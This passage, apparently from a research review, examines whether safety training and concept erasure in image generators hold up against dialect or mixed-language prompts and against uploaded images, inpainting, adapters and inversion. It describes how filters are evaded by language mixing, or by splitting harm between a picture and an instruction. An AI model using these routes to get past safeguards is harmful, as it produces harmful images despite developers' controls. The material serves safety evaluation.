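The opposite mix, "Ek dog sofe par so raha hai", makes much the same request but keeps the erased word in English and puts the rest in Hindi. On the word-based view, suppression should be weaker for "kutta" in an English sentence than for "dog" in a Hindi one. On the image-based view, it should be equal, as long as the original generator draws similar dogs from both. A harmless control would use "billi", the Hindi word for cat. If the original generator drew cats from "billi" and the edited one drew them only from "cat", the safety training would have damaged its handling of Hindi words in general.

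### How much the generator still understands

*DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse an image generator performs when one word in a harmless prompt is replaced with a dialect equivalent, such as "bathroom" with the British "loo". Two speakers of the dialect confirmed that both versions of each prompt meant the same thing. The benchmark has about 4,200 prompts and covers standard American English and five other varieties.

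In prompts of up to six words, the dialect word lowered the match between picture and request by 27% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 32% for FLUX.1-dev. In prompts of nine or more words, the losses were 16% and 21%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the added context, which helps the model interpret an unfamiliar word. Another possible reason is that one missing object lowers the match score less when the prompt describes many things. These figures measure what the generators can draw and involve no safety training or filter.

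The loss also varied by dialect. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and short prompts, it was 9% for British English, 20% for African American English and 42% for Indian English. A generator can therefore draw most of the scene but miss the changed word, so a safety test needs to check that the generator understands each changed word.

Suppression may hold even if a model learns to understand dialect better. Zhou and colleagues trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to recognize dialect words, which brought its results for all five dialects up to the level of standard English. If that training moves the embedding of "loo" close to that of "bathroom", an edit that suppresses one should also suppress the other. Rewriting prompts into standard English before generating the image would have a similar effect, because the generator would receive the word its safety training covered.

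### Mixed prompts from four university towns

For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Mangalore and Phagwara in India, Kano in Nigeria and Cape Coast in Ghana. Each university was to recruit up to 200 students, supervised by up to 15 faculty members, and collect 5,000 prompts over 12 weeks. After workshops on AI safety, the students typed prompts into a website that showed 12 pictures for each prompt, drawn from seven generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Google's Imagen 2. They submitted the pictures they considered harmful and explained why. They could write in any language, although the students' training materials were in English.

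The students submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures. About 20% of the prompts switch language within a sentence. The collection contains only pictures that a student judged harmful, so it can't show how often generators produce unsafe pictures. Some of the harm came from misinterpreted prompts. For example, when a student in Ghana asked for an Ewe surgeon, meaning a surgeon from the Ewe people, the generator drew a white man operating on a sheep.

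Rastogi and colleagues tested whether mixing languages hides harm from two text filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API. They ran the mixed prompts through both filters, then translated the non-English parts with Google Translate and tested the English versions. All the figures in the table concern filters, and none measures safety in a generator's weights.

| Filter's decision | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
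|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English, but it passed 39% of those (2.13% of all prompts) in their mixed-language versions. Perspective API passed 25% of the prompts it had flagged in English. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixed-language prompts can get around filters that would catch the English versions.

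That is true of individual prompts, but filters also wrongly flag some mixed prompts, and the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. In one published example, a filter flagged a request for a man holding "igiya" but passed it when the word was changed to "rope". ShieldGemma flagged 4.90% of the mixed prompts and 5.46% of the English ones, while Perspective API flagged 20.63% and 20.93%. A person who writes mixed prompts may therefore have harmless requests blocked about as often as harmful ones slip through.

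Chance could explain much of the remaining difference. If the comparison used all of the roughly 4,100 mixed prompts, Perspective API passed about 216 prompts only in their mixed form and flagged about 204 only in that form. A gap of 12 among 420 disagreements could easily be chance. ShieldGemma's corresponding counts were about 87 and 64, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Translation errors may have caused some of the disagreements too. Google Translate can choose a harsher or milder word than the student intended, so the filter judges a different request. Rastogi and colleagues don't report checking the translations. They acknowledge that languages were sometimes misidentified automatically, so some "mixed" prompts may just contain an unusual name. Even with a perfect translation, the filter's decision on the English prompt could be wrong, because filters can overreact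 to English words as well.

ShieldGemma let through about 95% of the English versions, even though students had judged at least one picture from each prompt harmful. The workshops had encouraged innocent-sounding prompts, and many of the harms were stereotypes or religious offenses, which such filters may not cover. For this collection, the limits of text filters in English matter far more than language mixing.

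### Five dialects from filter to picture

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested more of the system, including the generated images. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into each of African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. This gave 23,080 dialect prompts, each with a standard counterpart.

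A second language model translated these prompts back into standard English, and an automatic judge found the same content in 98.5% of the pairs. This suggests that the prompts kept their meaning, but it can't show that people write this way, and no native speakers checked the prompts.

The next table shows the percentage of prompts that each of three text filters flagged, calculated from the published changes. Latent Guard was introduced with the CoPro dataset, and NSFW-T is an open-source classifier.

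| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmful | NSFW-T, harmless | Latent Guard, harmful | Latent Guard, harmless | OpenAI Moderation API, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6 | 15.6 | 37.3 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| African American | 88.1 | 32.4 | 52.4 | 8.1 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 76.1 | 43.8 | 45.2 | 2.8 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 74.1 | 21.3 | 41.9 | 8.6 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 69.4 | 15.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 29.8 |
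| Jamaican | 73.2 | 8.0 | 41.7 | 6.5 | 25.4 |

Dialect speakers face both wrongly blocked requests and missed harm, but from different filters. NSFW-T blocked almost three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in standard English. OpenAI's filter almost never blocked a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it caught 15% fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues also count Latent Guard's higher rates on harmful prompts as "over-flagging", but a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts. Latent Guard did better in Chicano English than in standard English, catching more harmful prompts and blocking fewer harmless ones.

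To test whether the filters react to any unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until their CLIP embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions. The typos hardly changed how many harmless prompts NSFW-T blocked, so it was evidently reacting to something specific in the dialects. The result for OpenAI's filter is less clear, because typos matched to Jamaican English lowered its detection of harm by 2.8 percentage points, compared with a total drop of 4.6 for the dialect itself.

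Kim and colleagues next ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its original weights, before any safety training and with no other safeguards. Two image classifiers gave the pictures nearly the same unsafe scores in every dialect. On harmful prompts, one classifier's average score was 9.6 for standard English and at most 1.6 points higher for the dialects. The other's average was 51.3 for standard English and differed by at most 1.7 points for the dialects. These scores suggest that the generator interpreted the dialect prompts well enough to produce harmful images.

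This seems to contradict DialectGen, where changing one word did considerable damage, probably because the two studies changed different parts of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues replaced the most important word, while Kim and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to keep the specific terminology of harmful prompts. Their published examples change mostly grammar and spelling, and keep the word "thief". Their harmful prompts come from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), which found that in some categories a few distinctive terms usually carry the unsafe meaning. A dialect version that keeps those terms is more like using "dog" in a Hindi sentence than "kutta" in an English one. It therefore tests whether safety depends on the surrounding words, which is the easier of the two cases for the word-based view.

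### A learned safeguard that spoils harmless pictures

PromptGuard, which adds a learned vector to the prompt, is the closest thing to trained-in safety in *Not Safe for All*. Kim and colleagues took pairs of matching harmful prompts, one in dialect and one in standard language, that both produced unsafe images without protection. They then generated the images again with PromptGuard. As measured by one of the image classifiers, PromptGuard removed 85% to 95% of the harm for the five dialects and 86% to 88% for the standard prompts. Dividing the dialect reduction by the standard one gives transfer ratios between 0.97 and 1.10, so the suppression carried over almost completely.

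PromptGuard spoiled many more harmless pictures when the prompts were in dialect. Kim and colleagues counted a picture as spoiled when PromptGuard lowered its CLIP similarity to the standard prompt by more than 0.1. It spoiled 20% of the pictures for standard prompts, 40% for Indian English and 50% for Chicano English. The measure is crude, since a change of style or layout can also lower the similarity, but the gap remained at every threshold they tried.

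Some of the apparent suppression may therefore occur because the protected generator no longer understands the prompt. If every spoiled picture counts as such a case, correcting for competence lowers the transfer ratio for Chicano English from 0.97 to about 0.83, so most of the suppression would still carry over.

SLD, which steers the generator while it produces an image, spoiled fewer than 1% of harmless pictures in every dialect, but it removed only 34% to 46% of the harm from the dialect prompts. The stronger safeguard did more damage, which fits the trade-off view, though this compares only two methods and neither changes the weights. The trade-off view also doesn't explain why harmless pictures are damaged more when the request is in Chicano English. Perhaps unfamiliar wording gives the generator a weaker signal, which the learned vector can more easily override.

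### What the filters suggest about weights

Filter failures may overstate how often mixed prompts would defeat safety trained into the generator. A filter processes the prompt separately, so it can fail to recognize "kutta" while the generator still produces a dog. When the safety is in the generator's own text encoder or cross-attention weights, a word too unfamiliar to trigger the suppression may also be too unfamiliar to produce the dog, as with full translations. A filter and a generator whose safety training used the same English examples could well have similar blind spots, though, because both may learn to associate harm with particular wordings.

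However, they can't show that such safety is reliable, since "kutta", like "perro", might produce dogs through a part of its embedding that the edit doesn't change. And if the safety is in the image layers, a text filter provides hardly any evidence about it.

Kim and colleagues' training experiment may be more helpful to developers. When they trained a text classifier on standard English alone, the rate at which it wrongly blocked prompts differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points between dialect and standard English. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the gap fell to 0.1 points. That suggests adding a few dialect examples to a generator's safety training might also help a lot. But GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and the harmless prompts were full of photographic terms such as lens sizes. The classifier may have learned to recognize these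 patterns, which would make the problem look easier than it is.

Some evidence from language models suggests that internal signals can persist when a prompt mixes languages. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, used questions in Hindi or English to train simple classifiers to detect false answers from the internal activity of three language models. On questions that mixed the two languages, the classifiers scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Oppong and colleagues' tests, by contrast, most of the English refusal signal disappeared after full translation into four African languages. Mixed text may preserve more of a signal because part of the text stays familiar, but the two studies examined different signals and languages, and neither involved images.

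In one study, *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) report that three commercial systems produced harmful pictures more often from informally spelled Hindi-English prompts than from the original English ones. Those systems can refuse or filter requests, so we can't tell from this result whether suppression in the weights failed.

To find out, a researcher could turn off a generator's filters and give the versions from before and after safety training the two kinds of mixed prompt, along with harmless controls. Generating ten pictures per prompt, as Leng and colleagues did, would give an unsafe rate for each prompt instead of a single yes or no. People who mix the languages in daily life should write the prompts, because a machine translator may keep the words that the test is meant to change.

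## Does suppression trained on prompts hold when the input is an image?

A mixed-language prompt still goes through the text encoder, where an edit may catch it, but a photograph can reach the image network by another route. Suppose a developer has erased "dog" from a generator, and a user uploads a photograph of a dog with the instruction "make it look like a watercolor". The prompt never mentions a dog, so an edit that responds to the word isn't triggered. Whether the output still shows a dog depends largely on how the photograph enters the generator.

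### Starting from a partly noised picture

In image-to-image generation, the generator compresses the photograph to a latent, adds some noise and then denoises it, guided by the prompt. The user sets the amount of noise with a setting usually called strength, from 0 to 1, which also determines how many denoising steps the generator runs. With a strength of 0.3 and a schedule of 50 steps, it runs about 0.3 × 50 = 15 steps and skips the first 35. When it works from text alone, the generator uses those 35 steps to turn pure noise into something recognizable as a dog.

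The formula for adding noise shows how much of the photograph remains. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.6 at the starting point, the latent is

$$z_t=\sqrt{0.6}\,z_0+\sqrt{0.4}\,\epsilon\approx0.77\,z_0+0.63\,\epsilon$$

The dog is already in the image before the prompt has any effect, and suppression that works through the prompt can influence only the last 15 steps, which mostly determine texture and detail. At a strength of 1, all 50 steps run, starting from almost pure noise, so the photograph hardly matters and suppression should work about as well as it does with a typed prompt alone.

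A prompt can still change a picture a lot at intermediate settings. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (Das, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied SDEdit, an early technique of this kind, to pictures of six celebrities with the prompt "random man" or "random woman". The pictures' CLIP similarity to the celebrity's name fell from 0.23–0.26 to 0.11–0.17. But those prompts named something to draw in place of the celebrity, which a request for a watercolor doesn't do.

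Lu and colleagues measured something similar by having the original generator start a picture and a generator with the concept erased finish it. When the original did the first ten of the 50 steps, the erased concept appeared in 62.1% of the pictures finished by UCE and 54.8% of those finished by ESD-x, compared with 78.0% when the original did every step. The rate was 36.9% for ESD-u, which changes the image layers, and 3.2% for gradient ascent. Having the original do ten steps instead of five raised the rate by 17 points for ESD-x but only 4 for ESD-u. Changes to the image layers therefore seem to suppress a concept better once a picture has begun to form. A strength of 0.3 is a much harder case, since it corresponds to a picture with 35 steps done.

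### Filling a gap in a picture

In inpainting, the user masks part of a picture and the generator redraws only that part. The image layers use the surroundings to determine what to draw in the gap. If the mask covers the middle of a dog but leaves the head and tail visible, the most plausible filling is a dog's body, even if the prompt is empty.

Lu and colleagues classified whole pictures and also scored the masked region alone for CLIP similarity to the erased concept. The original generator scored 29.5. The three methods that edit only cross-attention scored between 26.3 and 26.9, while ESD-u scored 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. The task-vector method had resisted textual inversion but still filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

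The ranking of the methods again suggests that cross-attention edits are less effective against image inputs. Individual scores are hard to interpret, though. On ordinary prompts, gradient ascent scored 24.3 even though a classifier recognized the concept in only 0.6% of its pictures, so a score in the mid-twenties doesn't mean that the pictures contain the concept.

### A second attention branch for reference pictures

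A user may also want a new picture of the dog in the photograph, for example on a beach. A reference-image adapter does this by turning the photograph into embeddings and giving them their own attention branch, next to the one for text. The layer adds the two results:

$$Z'=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK_{\text{text}}^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\text{text}}+\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK_{\text{image}}^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\text{image}}$$

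The adapter uses its own matrices to compute the keys and values for the image, so a UCE edit does not change the second term. An edit that also changes the queries, which both terms share, could affect the second term, but it is not trained to do so.

Suppose each branch contributes one unit of "dog" to some patch of the picture, and an edit to the text branch removes 80% of its share. If the prompt is "a dog on a beach", the total falls from 2 to 1.2, a reduction of 40%. If the prompt is just "on a beach", only the image branch contributes, and the total stays at 1. (The later layers don't respond in proportion, so the real effect on the picture could be larger or smaller.)

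Developers can also put safety training in the added branch. Lei and colleagues use the same sum in PSA, but their second branch takes a description of the user instead of a picture, and they train only that branch. A developer could train an adapter's image branch in much the same way to suppress harmful reference pictures, although anyone with the weights could replace the adapter.

### How often erased objects reappear

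The benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) compared text prompts with two other kinds of input. The researchers used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each class, they generated 150 pictures from simple prompts such as "a photo of" the object and used an object detector to check whether the object appeared.

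With text prompts, the original generator drew the object in 96.14% of pictures on average. The rate fell to 26.47% with ESD, 18.47% with UCE and 15.00% with Receler. Cars were the hardest class to suppress for all three methods and still appeared in 44% to 59% of pictures.

The second kind of input is a learned embedding, which Weng and colleagues obtained by textual inversion from a reference picture. When the inversion could use the edited generator's weights, the erased object reappeared about nine times in ten under ESD and UCE, and a little over half the time under Receler. When it could use only the original generator, the rates were roughly two fifths under ESD, a third under UCE and an eighth under Receler, which was slightly lower than Receler's rate for text prompts. A learned embedding still goes through the text branch, so these results don't show what happens when an input bypasses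 that branch.

The third kind, an inverted latent, does bypass the suppression. Inversion runs the denoising process backwards from a finished picture to find the noise that would lead to it. Starting from that noise with an empty prompt, all three edited generators drew the object more than 90% of the time when the inversion used their own weights. When it used the original generator's weights, the rate fell to a little under 60% for ESD and about 80% for Receler, but stayed at about 95% for UCE. That fits the way UCE works, since an empty prompt gives its edit almost nothing to act on.

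In the tests without access to the edited weights, adding the name of the erased object to the prompt made the object less likely to appear. Under Receler, the name lowered the rate from about four fifths to just over a quarter, while the word "object" lowered it to a little over half. Under UCE, "object" lowered the rate nearly as much as the name did. The drop with the name is consistent with the view that suppression depends on the word, but any prompt disturbs the path back to the original picture. Weng and colleagues give no rates for the unedited generator with inverted latents, so we can't calculate how much of the drop is due to safety training.

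### Copying a picture is not drawing one

High rates with an empty prompt are weaker evidence than they seem, because a generator that retraces its own steps may just be copying the input image. This problem is clearest in the main experiment by Das and colleagues, who used SDXL to make 50 pictures of each of nine subjects: nudity, two copyrighted characters and six celebrities. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 with UCE, MACE or Moderator (which subtracts a task vector from the weights), then had it reconstruct each picture with an empty prompt. For nudity, the perceptual distance between the input and the reconstruction was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as with the unedited model.

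Das and colleagues conclude that these methods don't erase concepts, and suggest that they depend too heavily on the text. The suggestion is plausible, but the test can't establish either claim. In its standard form, the kind of inversion they used works out the noise $\epsilon_t$ that each step needs in order to arrive at the next stored latent. With $\mu_t$ for the network's own estimate and $\sigma_t$ for the noise level, generation computes

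$$z_{t-1}=\mu_t(z_t)+\sigma_t\epsilon_t,\qquad\text{where}\qquad\epsilon_t=\frac{z_{t-1}-\mu_t(z_t)}{\sigma_t}$$

Putting the second expression into the first gives back $z_{t-1}$, whatever the network estimated. A generator that had never learned to draw people would return the nude picture just as faithfully. (The copies of celebrities were less exact, and some edited generators copied them more closely than the original did, so the actual procedure can't have matched this form perfectly.)

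A user gains little from getting their own picture back almost unchanged. A generator is more dangerous if it adds harmful content to a picture or puts its subject into a new harmful scene, and a reconstruction test with an empty prompt doesn't measure either risk.

Ordinary uploads also differ from the inputs in M-ErasureBench. Weng and colleagues generated their reference pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself, so the model could certainly draw them. Someone who uploads a photograph to an editing service usually adds an instruction, and doesn't fit an embedding to the photograph or invert it with the service's weights. Ordinary image-to-image generation also adds random noise, which destroys some of the information that inversion is designed to keep. The results for inverted latents therefore probably overstate how often an erased object would survive an ordinary edit, at least at high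 strength.

### A defense that adds noise

Weng and colleagues propose a defense called IRECE, which needs no retraining. Partway through generation, it uses cross-attention to find the parts of the latent that respond to the erased concept's name and replaces them with fresh noise. The generator then redraws those parts, while the rest of the picture stays much the same.

In the hardest setting, with inverted latents, an empty prompt and access to the edited weights, IRECE reduced how often the object appeared by 58 percentage points for ESD, 52 for Receler and 40 for UCE. (The paper's abstract gives the reduction as "up to 40%", although 40 is the smallest of the three.) The object still appeared in a third to just over half of the pictures, more often than with plain text prompts.

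IRECE changes no weights, so it isn't a form of safety training. It also needs the concept's name to find the concept in the picture, so it would miss a harm that nobody had listed. Weng and colleagues don't test IRECE on the original generator, a test that would show how much the edited weights contribute to what appears in the concept's place.

### What editing services block

Evaluations of current editing systems use ordinary uploads, but their results combine the effects of safety training and filters. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked the system to hide sensitive content, and three asked for something harmful. The paper tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, the last both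 as an online service and as downloaded weights. The table shows the percentage of requests that each system blocked.

| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT Image | Qwen, service | Qwen, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Unsafe | Hide sensitive content | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
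| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 | 0.0 |

Whether Gemini and GPT Image blocked a request depended far more on the instruction than on the picture. Given a harmful instruction, they blocked safe and unsafe pictures almost equally often. The Qwen service blocked few requests overall, and its blocking depended mainly on the picture.

Gemini and GPT Image both blocked neutral edits more often when the picture was unsafe, so "vision-blind" is too strong a description even of them. The difference was largest for sexual pictures. Over all nine instructions, GPT Image accepted 60.4% of requests with safe pictures from the sexual category and 14.8% with unsafe ones. For hate, it accepted 65.9% with safe pictures and 68.1% with unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast between the categories to two causes: nudity detectors are mature, and hate depends more on context. They also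 acknowledge that it is debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent photograph.

Harmless pictures with sensitive themes also led to more blocking. Gemini blocked 10.9% of harmless edits to the benchmark's safe pictures, but only 3.6% of the same edits to 200 everyday photographs. For GPT Image, the figures were 7.0% and 0.7%. (The first figure in each pair is calculated from the acceptance rates, because the published comparison also counts edits to unsafe pictures.)

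These results don't measure trained-in safety, because Yang and colleagues recorded whether a system returned a picture but didn't check what it showed. If safety training had led the model to draw something milder, the request would still have counted as accepted. The zeros for Qwen's downloaded weights therefore mean that the model never refused, but they don't show how harmful its pictures were.

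### The same harm through different inputs

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did examine the output. The researchers wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned each into four requests: a text prompt, an edit of one picture, a combination of two pictures and a series of edits. In the versions with pictures, each part was meant to look harmless by itself. Three language models that read images judged the results, and their average scores agreed closely with those of three human raters. The table gives the percentage of harmful results for five of the systems tested.

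| System | Text prompt | Editing | Combining pictures | Series of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | | 53.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | | 60.2 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 |

Editing produced more harm than text prompts in both commercial systems, but less in all eight open models that could do both. The open models probably produced less because a model that can't carry out a complicated edit can't produce the harmful picture either. OmniGen2's harm rate, for example, falls steeply on the hardest tasks. The commercial systems are better at editing and refused picture requests only by blocking the whole request, so harm probably rose because their filters missed it when it was split between the picture and the instruction.

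The rise also didn't occur in every model. For Gemini, combining pictures led to no more harmful output than text prompts did. UniSAFE doesn't compare any model before and after safety training, so it's still unknown how much of the suppression carries over from text to pictures.

### What image pairs might change

Methods that train on pairs of pictures, such as AlignGuard and DUO, seem the most likely to work on image inputs. The experiments by Weng, Das and Lu and their colleagues did not include either method, so this expectation is based on how the methods work and on results for other methods that change the image layers.

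DUO trains on harmful pictures with noise added, which is also what the generator receives when a user uploads such a picture for editing. Its training also relies less on prompts than ESD's does, so its suppression should depend less on the prompt containing a particular word. The low rates for gradient ascent show that changing the weights can keep a concept from returning even after another generator has started the picture. However, gradient ascent badly damaged unrelated concepts, and DUO might not suppress the target concept as thoroughly.

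Even good suppression may produce poor results at low strength, because a generator with 15 steps left can't easily redraw a nude person as a clothed one and may return a damaged nude instead. DUO produced corrupted pictures under textual inversion, so this is a real possibility, and people would have to check the output.

A direct test could use real photographs of dogs as a harmless stand-in for unsafe images. A researcher would erase dogs from one copy of a generator with ESD-x and from another with DUO, then give both copies and the original the same photographs at several strengths, with instructions that never mention a dog. If the two copies suppressed typed requests equally well but only the DUO copy removed dogs from the photographs, that would be strong evidence that training on pictures had taught it something beyond the words. The researcher could also run the photographs through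 a reference-image adapter, where the generator has to draw a new dog instead of returning the one in the photograph.
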